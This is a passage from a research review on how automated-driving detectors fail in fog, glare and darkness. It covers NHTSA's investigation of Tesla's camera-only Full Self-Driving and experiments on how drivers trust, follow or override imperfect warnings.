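Edited photographs can be a misleading test of how detectors perform in darkness. All four detectors withstood at least 88% darkening on average, but the real camera that Perez and colleagues tested performed much worse at night than by day. Darkening a daytime photograph probably preserves detail that a camera would not record in the dark.

Pettersen and Zhu used artificial bad weather to retrain a detector that finds cones for a driverless racing car. The first round of training raised its overall score from 83.9% to 89.6% and its score in sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. Later rounds did not raise the overall score further, and every retrained version did worse than the original in snow.

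### Telling an empty road from a blind camera

Thick fog can hide people on the road from a camera. The detector then reports nothing, just as it would if the road were empty. Degradation detection is meant to tell these two cases apart.

Engineers can use several clues to tell when a vehicle's perception is impaired. Washed-out contrast, saturated pixels or a blurred patch that stays in place while the scene moves can indicate a blinded camera. If the detector starts to pick up lane markings and other cars only at short range, its detection range has probably fallen. A car with several kinds of sensor can compare their readings, and a car with a detailed map can check whether it detects the signs marked on the map.

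The software combines such clues into a score and issues a warning when the score exceeds a threshold. Setting this threshold involves the same trade-off as in the detector itself, since a threshold that is too low triggers warnings about harmless haze and one that is too high misses dangerous glare. To be useful, a correct warning must also come while the car still has room to stop.

In the experiment by Pettersen and Zhu, a system that monitored only average detector confidence would have had little warning of failures caused by changes in lighting. Average confidence declined gradually as fog thickened, as a designer would want, but it hardly moved over most of the range of lighting changes. The two YOLO detectors first failed at an average strength of only about 20% for shadow and 25% for brightness. Some of these failures were changes of label or position, which matter less than missing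 an object altogether.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public record of whether vehicles detect when their perception is degraded on real roads comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone.

Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems in mid-2021 and, as part of that change, developed software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed its official report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the degradation software the next day.

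NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles and four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. At this stage, NHTSA described the suspected defect broadly, as FSD's failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. NHTSA sent Tesla a first set of questions in November, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024).

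On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the last stage before a recall or the closing of a case. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, and the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The suspected defect was now more specific: that the degradation software fails to detect when the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver in time.

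In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system missed common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the driver had neither reliable detection nor a timely warning that detection had become unreliable.

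Press reports disagree about the injuries. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports one injury and one death. NHTSA's table lists two "injury incidents" but only one injured person, along with one fatal crash and one death. The most likely explanation is that the fatal crash is also one of the two injury incidents, which would support Electrek's count.

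The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Without the number of miles that FSD has driven in poor visibility, these counts can't show how often the system fails.

Tesla estimated that its updated degradation software might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated versions. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

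NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, makes 24 requests. One concerns a 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its chime. Without a sound, drivers can notice the alert only by looking at the screen. The agency asks why Tesla made the change and requests any studies of how it affects drivers' ability to recognise that they need to step in. The letter gives only the year of the change, so it is unclear how many of the nine crashes came afterwards.

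In another request, NHTSA requires Tesla to state how long FSD takes to recognise a visibility problem once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. NHTSA asks for hit and false alarm counts and the thresholds behind them. It also asks whether updates that reduced needless braking in poor visibility changed the rate of missed detections. These answers would supply many of the numbers a driver needs to decide whether to follow or override the system.

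In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether two claims about FSD imply more capability than the system has. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

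Tesla's general position is that FSD requires a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Level 2 requires the same. But an attentive driver can see glare on the windscreen without knowing whether the cameras can work despite it.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. Answers about the alert's colour and chime and about reaction times were still due in August. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, includes no answer from Tesla and no recall or closure in this case. NHTSA has raised concerns about the system but has not concluded it is defective.

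### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar

Musk defended Tesla's removal of radar from its cars in direct messages to Electrek. He argued that cameras had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than information, and that a car would be safer with cameras alone. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. It also reports that Tesla engineers had warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

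Tesla has given the regulator, NHTSA, an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The contents are not public, but Electrek infers from the title that they include Tesla's own evidence in favour of radar.

Signal detection theory can make the disagreement more exact. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera has a d′ of 3 in clear air and 1 in fog, that a radar has a d′ of 1 in both, and that the two sensors' errors are independent. If the software weights each sensor in proportion to its d′, the combined d′ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the two values. If it always weights them equally, the combined d′ is their sum divided by √2.

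| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Camera and radar, each with the weight it deserves | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Camera and radar, always weighted equally | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If the software weights camera and radar equally, adding radar makes the system worse in clear air, as Musk argued, but about 40% more sensitive in fog. Because most driving takes place in clear air, cameras alone could perform better on average over all miles even if radar helped a great deal in fog. With the right weights, radar doesn't reduce sensitivity in either condition. But to choose those weights, the software needs a measure of how well the camera is working at that moment, which degradation detection is supposed to provide.

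Radar could also help a vehicle recognize when its camera is impaired. If the radar still tracks a vehicle ahead that the camera has lost, the camera may be impaired. A system with only cameras has to infer this from the impaired images themselves.

Fog can hide a stopped car from both the driver and the camera while radar still receives an echo from it, which is another reason for a supervised car to carry radar. The benefit is less certain for pedestrians, whose echoes are much weaker.

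## What do people do with detections and warnings that are sometimes wrong?

Under the two-cutoff rule, a driver should need less evidence to brake after an alarm than when there is no alarm, and the gap between the two cutoffs should be wider when the detector is more accurate. In experiments, most people adjust their cutoffs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They often rely too little on an accurate detector and too much on an inaccurate one, and the errors they have experienced affect how they respond to the next signal.

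### Shifting too little, and too much

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a simulated production plant. The students had a two-state warning indicator, and Meyer varied its validity, meaning how well its warnings matched the true state. They took some account of validity but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. A worthless warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the rule calls for the same cutoff whether or not the indicator gives a warning, and any response to the warning is overreliance.

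Bartlett and McCarley found the opposite error when the aid was good. Their participants judged whether a pattern of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, either alone or with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The study compared the results with seven statistical models of how people might combine their own judgement with an aid's. People with the aid performed about as well as the two least efficient models predicted, far below what they could have achieved by weighing both judgements properly. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports similarly inefficient use of an aid in a security task that is closer to a driver's, because people had to decide whether a target was there.

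A common explanation is that people use two cutoffs but keep them too close together. Duncan-Reid and McCarley call this strategy "sluggish" because people shift their cutoff towards each answer from the aid, but by less than they should. We can't tell from average scores whether every shift is small, since someone who follows the aid on some trials and ignores it on others could get much the same score.

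In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that people were better at telling two cases apart with aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time, but not with an aid that was right 60% of the time. Yet people came closest to the best performance possible with a given aid when they used the least accurate one. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis, explains that the less information an aid provides, the closer the best strategy comes to ignoring it, so people who partly ignore every aid look most skilful with a bad one.

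Meyer's students, however, did not ignore worthless warnings. This conflicts with *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), in which people tended to ignore cues of low or no validity and to rely only on highly valid ones. Those cues were colours, green for safe and red for danger, shown before the numbers people had to judge. A worthless warning may be harder to ignore when it appears alongside the thing being judged, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

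### What false alarms and misses teach

Meyer's results also suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts: compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means assuming the road is safe when no alarm sounds. Meyer's later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built this distinction into a general account of how people respond to warnings. It implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, making drivers slower to act on the next alarm, while misses should reduce reliance, making drivers check the road more often.

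If the two effects were separate, engineers could use the detection threshold to choose which behaviour to protect. With a low threshold, drivers would respond slowly to alarms but could relax between them, while with a high one they would respond at once but would have to keep looking for what the detector had missed.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the effects of false alarms and misses in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid that was prone to one error or the other. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and hurt overall performance more. A plausible reason is that false alarms are hard to overlook and so reduce trust in the whole system, whereas a miss can pass unnoticed if nothing bad follows.

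The harm from lost reliance depends on the task. In the experiment, people who could rely on the aid were free to concentrate on tracking. In a Level 2 car, the driver should be watching the road anyway, so a driver who no longer assumes the road is clear when the detector is silent is doing what the design requires. Lost compliance has no such benefit, because it delays the response to a true alarm.

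Drivers' responses also depend on the kind of false alarm. In a simulator experiment, Lees and Lee distinguished random false alarms from unnecessary ones, which are responses to a real situation that turns out to need no action. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and compliance, but unnecessary ones tended to strengthen both. A driver who can see what set off the alarm learns something about how the detector works, even when there was no need to brake. In fog, the driver may not see the cause, so an unnecessary alarm may seem random.

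### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it improves people's performance rather than worsening it. A line fitted to the results crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of about 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

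Someone who followed the two-cutoff rule perfectly would never do worse with an aid, because a person can always ignore it. The 70% figure therefore describes how people misuse poor aids, and it should vary with the people and the task. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when people had a lot to do at once, which suggests that busy people rely on an aid even when it is poor. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiment, the 60% aid neither improved nor worsened performance.

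The estimate is also hard to apply to cars. Reliability here means the share of all judgements that are correct, which depends heavily on how often there is something to detect. If a pedestrian is present in 1 of every 1,000 moments, a detector that never reports anything is 99.9% reliable. The detector in the earlier fog example, which misses 40% of pedestrians, is about 95% reliable. Both are far above the 70% line, so a driver can't use that line to decide whether a detector is worth having. The detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, together with how well the driver can see unaided, are more useful.

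### Pedestrian alerts in a simulator

Experiments on imperfect warnings in driving are closer to the driver's task but tend to be small. In *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms*, Alyamani, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested pedestrian alerts in a simulator built around a full-size car. Forty-eight drivers completed the study. Twelve had no alerts, and twelve had each of three kinds: sound with a dashboard display, the display with a vibrating seat, and all three together. Each driver encountered eight pedestrians who stepped into the road. Drivers with alerts also got two false alarms, one near a parked truck and one near people who were only walking along the street. Nobody had told them to expect alerts.

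True alerts appeared to help most when drivers were likely to overlook the pedestrian. When a pedestrian crossed from the left, about 80% of drivers with alerts stopped, while none of those without alerts did. About 20% of drivers braked at the false alarms, and one stopped completely. No driver without alerts braked in the same places.

Most drivers therefore handled the false alarms in line with the two-cutoff rule for a clear view. They could see that nobody was crossing, and they drove on. But of the 36 drivers with alerts, 13 said the false alarms confused them, including ten who wondered whether they had missed a pedestrian. Eighteen said they drove more cautiously, seven trusted the system less, and three began to ignore alerts. Three reported stress or anxiety, and all of them had the version that combined sound, display and vibration.

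Alyamani and colleagues describe the increase in stopping as significant, but no p-value in their published analysis is below the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 12 drivers in each group, the differences between the three kinds of alert are unreliable too. Eight of every ten alerts were true, a much higher share than drivers would get from a detector of rare hazards. The study can't show how compliance changes after months in which nearly every alarm is false.

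### Takeover requests that are false or missing

In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022), false alarms lowered trust less than missed takeover requests did. Students played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car as it approached eight events, such as a deer or a cyclist ahead. One group got a correct takeover request each time. In a second group, four of the eight requests were false alarms. In a third, the car failed to issue four of the eight requests. The students rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds.

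Average trust was 7.97 with correct requests, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses. The difference between correct requests and false alarms was not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, who found that false alarms do more harm than misses, but the two studies measured different things. Trust ratings don't measure whether drivers override the vehicle, and a driver may report the same trust as before but respond more slowly to the next request.

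The errors also had different consequences. A false request interrupted a game that the student could resume from the same point, whereas a miss left the car heading towards a hazard without warning. Ayoub and colleagues had also told the students beforehand that errors could happen, which may have made the false requests easier to forgive. Drivers on a real motorway might be less tolerant if false requests interrupted their work every few minutes.

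Trust also varies widely between drivers, which averages hide. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) sorted 70 students from what appears to be the same experiment into three groups. The 31 "believers" had fairly high trust that tended to rise, and the 16 "disbelievers" had low or falling trust. The other 23, the "oscillators", started with the highest trust, but it rose and fell with their most recent experience. The sorting also considered which errors each student had encountered, so the groups are not fixed personality types.

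### How drivers value a vehicle's suggestions

Whether drivers are right to reject a car's suggestion depends partly on what they want from the outcome. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*. In their first study, 315 people in China answered a questionnaire about three situations: avoiding a possible collision at a junction, overtaking and choosing a route. For each combination of the car's suggestion and the driver's decision, they rated the gain or loss in safety and time on a 21-point scale from −10 to 10. They had to assume that the car was always right. The questionnaire measured how people valued imagined outcomes, so it can't show how often they would accept a real suggestion.

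The average ratings for the possible collision were:

| | The car suggests avoiding | The car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| **The driver avoids** | +5.57 | +0.25 |
| **The driver does not avoid** | −3.96 | +2.77 |

For a car that is sometimes wrong, Zhang and colleagues combine these ratings according to its accuracy, p:

value of a decision = p × (rating if the suggestion is right) + (1 − p) × (rating if it is wrong)

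If the suggestion is wrong, the opposite suggestion would have been right, so the rating comes from the other column. The "actual achieved gain" is the total value of the driver's decisions, and the "optimal perceived gain" is the highest total the driver could have reached.

Based on the averages in the table, following the car's suggestion to avoid has the higher value if the car is right more than 21% of the time, but following its suggestion not to avoid has the higher value only if the car is right more than 79% of the time. As in the two-cutoff rule, a driver should be more willing to accept a warning than an all-clear, because failing to avoid a collision is worse than avoiding one that would not have happened.

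Failing to avoid a hazard lowers the rating by about 9.5 points and avoiding needlessly lowers it by about 2.5, which makes the first only about four times as bad. Most people would presumably put the real ratio much higher, but a scale that ends at 10 leaves them little room to do so. The 79% figure is therefore probably far too low a standard for trusting an all-clear.

The second study observed people's decisions in a simulator. The system told 54 people that it was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate, and they then heard its suggestions and responded by pressing a key. They followed the suggestions more often as the stated accuracy rose, but the percentage they followed was always lower than the stated accuracy. Based on the average ratings from the first study, following the system at 90% accuracy was the better choice in all three situations, so by that standard people overrode it too often.

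A third study tested time pressure by giving another 54 people between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds to respond to a system that was 90% accurate. With the shortest limit, they followed the suggestion more in the collision task and made the conservative choice more often in the other two tasks. Zhang and colleagues never showed people the outcomes of their decisions, so participants could not learn from the system's errors as a driver might.

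### Switching off warnings, and braking for nothing

On real roads, drivers can reject a warning permanently by switching it off. *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies* (2018) reports an IIHS inspection of nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. Systems that warn of a collision ahead or brake to prevent one were on in 93% of the cars that had them, compared with only 51% for systems that warn drivers or steer when the car drifts out of its lane.

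Drivers may switch off a lane warning that is accurate but irritating, for instance when it sounds each time they change lanes without signalling. More recent IIHS checks have found lane systems switched on more often, so the 51% figure may describe older designs better than current ones. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of system shows that drivers don't reject driver assistance as a whole.

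A driver can't ignore a false alarm if the car brakes in response to it. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had 300 reports at the time. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in early 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA closed the case on 2 July 2026.

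NHTSA closed the investigation because reports had dropped and the braking had been shown to cause little hazard. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. The reports contain little information about how drivers adapted. Some may have kept a foot near the accelerator so they could cancel the braking, a habit that could also lead them to cancel braking for a real pedestrian.

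Fewer false alarms don't always mean a better detector. Reuters doesn't report how Tesla reduced them, and if Tesla simply raised the detection threshold, its cars may now miss more hazards. NHTSA asked about the same trade-off in its letter about Full Self-Driving, sent the day it closed the braking case.

### Following wrong advice against plain evidence

People sometimes follow a machine even when they can see the right answer. Vicente and Matute (2026) showed this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* with a made-up medical task. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and classified each sample as positive or negative by which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI's recommendation appeared next to each image. It was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always for the same kind of sample. That sample had 40% dark cells and 60% light in the first experiment, and 60% dark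 and 40% light in the other two.

In the third experiment, 243 people classified samples with no AI, with the AI, or with the AI after a warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes. Everyone then classified more samples without help. The table gives their error rates for the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| | First phase, with the AI on for those who had it | Second phase, with no AI for anyone |
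|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 4% | 6% |
| **AI, no warning** | 35% | 24% |
| **AI, with a warning** | 32% | 15% |

The two-cutoff rule shows roughly how much of this increase was unreasonable. People who make errors 4% of the time unaided have a d′ of about 3.5. Advice that is right five times in six should shift their cutoff by only about 0.5, which would raise their error rate to around 10%. The actual rate was more than three times that estimate. It varied widely between participants, which suggests that some followed nearly all of the wrong advice and others almost none.

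The AI was right 83% of the time, well above the 70% line, but across all six kinds of sample, people made errors in about 3% of cases without it and 6% to 7% with it. They were already more accurate than the AI, so it could do little to improve their accuracy. It did help with one other kind of sample, where the error rate was 13% without the AI, 3% with it, and 5% with both the AI and a warning.

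More than 80% of participants who had the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But they could not tell from the average which recommendations to reject. The same problem arises with a car that brakes reliably for most pedestrians but nearly always fails to brake for those in reflective clothing. A driver who knows roughly how often it fails overall could still rely on it when a pedestrian is wearing reflective clothing.

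The warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. When everyone later worked alone, the warned group did not differ significantly from either the unwarned group or people who had never had the AI. The same warning had worked better in the second experiment, where the error rate on the affected samples was about 17% with the warning and 30% without it.

In the first experiment, the wording of information about accuracy seemed to affect how often people made errors. The error rate was 29% among people who got no such information, 20% among those who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 13% among those who read that 20% were wrong. However, only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings can help but that stronger measures may be necessary.

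### What people think machines can see

Drivers may also follow a detector too readily because they assume that the same things are easy and hard for it as for them. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, asked 166 people to rate how well they themselves and current AI could recognise pictures of road signs. Some pictures were altered to mislead machine vision while leaving the sign readable to a person.

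People rated the altered signs as highly as the ordinary ones, around 6 out of 7. They gave low ratings only to scrambled pictures they could not read themselves. On average, they thought AI was slightly less capable than they were, but did not realise it could fail on a sign that looked normal to them.

Garcia and colleagues took the claim that AI would misread the altered signs from earlier research and did not test the software in any car. Their survey is therefore better evidence of what people believe than of how large the danger is. Those beliefs could still mislead a driver. For example, a driver who can plainly see a pedestrian and assumes the car has detected them too may wait for it to brake.

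### How the same driver can trust too much and too little

Most alarms turn out to be false, so a driver may underrely on the detector by hesitating at a true alarm. The detector is nearly always right when it is silent, so the same driver may also overrely on it by not checking the road during those periods.

A constant level of trust can also be too low in one situation and too high in another. Under the rule, the gap between the two cutoffs on the log-likelihood scale should be about 7.5 in the earlier clear-air example and 3.4 in the fog example. A driver who keeps a gap of 5.5 in both has, by Meyer and Kuchar's measure, about 0.7 times the warranted trust in clear air and 1.6 times in fog. Telling this driver to trust the car less would improve their decisions in fog but worsen them in clear air.

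## How does poor visibility change the decision to override?

In fog, the driver sees less, the detector may become less accurate, and the situation may feel more dangerous. Because these changes tend to happen together, if drivers brake more often when researchers add fog to a simulator, that result alone doesn't show which change caused the extra braking.

The reason a driver overrides the detector affects whether braking is right. Overriding because the detector has become less accurate may be a good decision, but a driver who overrides only out of fear may be stopping suddenly with an empty road ahead and a lorry behind.

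### Two opposing predictions

Drivers might rely on the vehicle more in fog because they can't see for themselves. Petersen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) expected this in *The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems*, arguing that feeling vulnerable makes people more willing to trust, so fog should increase both trust in the vehicle and reliance on it. Alternatively, drivers might intervene earlier, either because they doubt that the vehicle can see any better than they can or because they fear the consequences if it can't.

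Under the two-cutoff rule, either response can be right. The next table shows how often a driver who follows the rule would brake while the detector is silent. It starts with the figures from the earlier fog example and changes one thing at a time.

| What differs from clear air | Brakes for a pedestrian the detector has missed | Brakes when the road is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | Under 1% |
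| The driver sees worse | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |
| The detector is less accurate | 89% | 4% |
| A miss does ten times as much harm | 90% | 4% |
| The driver sees worse and the detector is less accurate | 36% | 9% |
| All three | 97% | 83% |

If only the driver's sight gets worse, as could happen in fog when the car's radar works as well as in clear air, the driver should rely on the detector, because the lack of a warning is still strong evidence that nothing is there. The driver should override more often if only the detector gets worse, for instance because dirt covers a camera on a clear day.

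The added danger in fog can strengthen or weaken the case for braking when the detector reports nothing. A miss may do more harm because a driver who reacts late has less chance to recover. But a needless stop may also do more harm because the driver behind may not see the brake lights in time. If a needless stop becomes ten times as harmful, and the driver and detector are both impaired, a driver following the rule would brake for under 1% of the pedestrians the detector misses, instead of 36%. The rule depends on the actual harm, but drivers act on how dangerous the situation feels.

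The last row describes an unusable car, since its driver would brake most of the time when nothing is in the road. Slowing down or switching the system off makes more sense in such conditions.

Researchers have measured how much drivers trust the car, how closely they watch the road, and whether they take over.

### Trust falls after errors, but not clearly in fog

Petersen and colleagues tested their prediction on 36 licensed drivers at the University of Michigan. The drivers sat in a simulated car that kept its lane and speed while they searched for a letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. From time to time the car approached a stopped vehicle. About eight seconds before the car would reach it, a recorded voice announced the vehicle, then said either that no action was needed or that the driver should take control, depending on the stopped vehicle's lane. The car could make an emergency stop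 but could not steer around an obstacle. Drivers gained one point for each Q they found and lost 25 for each collision or emergency stop.

Every driver completed four sessions of about ten minutes, one for each combination of visibility (clear air or fog) and warning accuracy (100% or 70%). Drivers could see a stopped vehicle from more than 300 metres away in clear air and from about 150 metres in fog. All the wrong warnings were false alarms, and Petersen and colleagues placed them early in the session because previous research suggested that early failures affect trust more.

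After each session, the drivers answered five questions about their trust, each on a seven-point scale. In preliminary results from 27 of them, trust was lower when the warnings were unreliable, while fog had only a minor effect. *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) appears to describe the completed experiment, with 37 drivers and the same combination of fog and unreliable warnings. There too, low reliability reduced trust but low visibility did not. Trust grew over time when the system was reliable.

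The researchers set the machine's accuracy and the fog independently, so this design can separate their effects. But the fog could have both reduced visibility and created a feeling of danger, and the design can't separate those two. The fog didn't change the penalty for a collision, which was 25 points in every session.

The fog in Petersen and colleagues' version was also thin enough for drivers to check a warning by looking up. A stopped vehicle came into view roughly one second after the announcement began and about seven seconds before the car reached it. Because the only errors were false alarms, no driver had to notice a vehicle that the system had missed. The simulator recorded takeovers, but the preliminary results cover only trust.

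*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) did include missing alarms. Nineteen students rode in a simulator that tilts and rotates with the simulated car. Each completed 16 three-minute drives with the same four hazards: a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle, a slow cyclist and an oncoming lorry in a nearby lane. In some drives an alarm sounded for all four hazards, and in others for none. The rest had all four correct alarms plus a false one, either early or late. Half the drives took place in sunshine and half in rain, with visibility of 240 metres. The students used buttons on the steering wheel to raise or lower a trust rating from 1 to 5.

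Average trust was 3.51 when every alarm sounded and 3.18 when none did, a significant difference. The students lowered their rating within ten seconds of a hazard in 67% of drives without alarms and 51% of drives with working alarms.

Sheng and colleagues found no significant effect of weather, but their published averages make that result hard to interpret. Trust averaged 3.47 in sun and 3.13 in rain, a gap as large as the one between working and missing alarms. At least one of the published numbers is also probably wrong. Each student had the same number of sunny and rainy drives, so the midpoint of the two weather averages should match the overall average. That midpoint is 3.30, but the figures for the different alarm types imply an overall average of about 3.36.

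There is little evidence that the rain frightened the students. Skin conductance peaks when a person is aroused, and the students had slightly fewer peaks in rain than in sun. Their pupils were wider in rain, which can indicate strain, but pupils also widen in darker scenes.

The results don't show how often the students would override. In half the drives the steering wheel and pedals had no effect, so the students couldn't take over. In the other half they could switch to manual driving, but Sheng and colleagues don't report how often the students did so. As in Michigan, the weather was independent of the alarms' accuracy, but it may have affected both how well the students could see and how much danger they felt.

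In these simulators, the detector was as accurate in fog and rain as in clear weather, so drivers had no reason to trust it less. On a real road, fog can impair the cameras too, so trusting the detector as much as in clear weather could be a mistake. The experiments suggest that drivers trust the detector less when they notice its errors, but in fog they may not notice a pedestrian it has missed.

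### Watching the road more closely

Fog may change how drivers behave even when their trust in the car stays the same. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the car more tended to monitor it less, but that fog weakened this link. Unreliable warnings did not weaken it, but they reduced how much trust improved drivers' performance on their other task.

Fog may weaken the link between trust and watching the road by keeping even trusting drivers alert. The link would also weaken if distrustful drivers watched the road less, perhaps because there was less to see. Either way, a driver's trust rating is a poorer guide to how closely they are watching in fog than in clear air.

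*Differences in drivers' dependence on AR warning information in urban driving environments* (2025), a study of warnings that appear to float on the road ahead, reports a similar result for darkness. In two experiments, people sat in a simulator and watched videos of a car travelling through a city at 50 km/h. Pedestrians ran into the road about 35 metres ahead, which left 2.5 seconds before a collision. An eye tracker helped measure how long each person took to perceive the danger.

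The first experiment had 52 participants, half of whom saw a flashing warning symbol when a pedestrian ran out. People who didn't see the symbol took 57.5% longer to perceive the pedestrian at night than by day, while those who saw it showed no significant difference. The warnings helped more at night. The published percentages imply that people without them took about 2.3 times as long as people with them by day, and about 3.3 times as long at night.

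The second experiment tested what happened when a warning failed. New participants first watched videos in which every warning worked, then videos in which one of three pedestrians ran out without a warning. The researchers compared the time these participants took to perceive that pedestrian with the times of people in the first experiment who had never seen a warning.

When a pedestrian appeared without a warning by day, novice drivers who had previously received warnings noticed the pedestrian later than novices who had never had them, which suggests that they had begun to wait for the warning symbol. At night, the two novice groups did not differ significantly. Experienced drivers who had received warnings showed no such dependence by day, and at night they noticed the pedestrian sooner than experienced drivers without warnings.

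Novices seemed to rely on the warnings only by day. Relying on them more at night would have been sensible, because the warnings were equally reliable at both times and the first experiment confirmed that people saw worse in the dark. The researchers' explanation is that night driving is more demanding and keeps people alert. Participants also reported being more suspicious of the warnings at night, even though the warnings helped most then.

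Practice could account for some of the result. People in the second experiment had already watched pedestrians run into the road, so they may have been expecting more. That might explain why experienced drivers did better at night than those without warnings, and it could have hidden some dependence among novices. The researchers also compared small groups of different people, and they give the size of the second experiment as 36 in one place and 32 in another. They measured how soon people perceived a danger, not whether they would have braked, and darkness could have affected both people's sight and their sense of danger.

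*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) compares high-risk and low-risk groups in drives with and without automation errors, to separate the effects of danger from those of machine error. Errors significantly affected trust and situation awareness, meaning how well people thought they understood what was happening around them. The overall effect of risk on awareness was not quite significant (p = 0.069). In drives with errors, though, the high-risk group reported greater awareness than the low-risk group.

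That would fit the idea that danger makes people more alert to a machine's mistakes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how risky they said the drive was, so the high-risk condition may not have felt more dangerous. The automation's errors again had the clearest effects. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the centre of the view more often when the automation made mistakes.

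### Taking over

Watching closely makes it possible for a driver to override the car, but doesn't show when they will decide to do so. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring that decision in an online experiment. 239 people in the United States watched a recording of a Level 2 car passing through ten junctions, either in sunshine or in fog and snow. They pressed the space bar if they felt unsafe and wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each junction.

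The car's errors were errors of braking, not detection. At a reliable junction it began slowing more than 60 metres before the stop line, and at an unreliable one it waited until it was less than 25 metres away and then braked hard. Liu and colleagues made the car less reliable overall in bad weather, as they would expect of a real one:

| Share of junctions where the car braked smoothly | Sunshine | Fog and snow |
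|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | No |
| 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | No | Yes |

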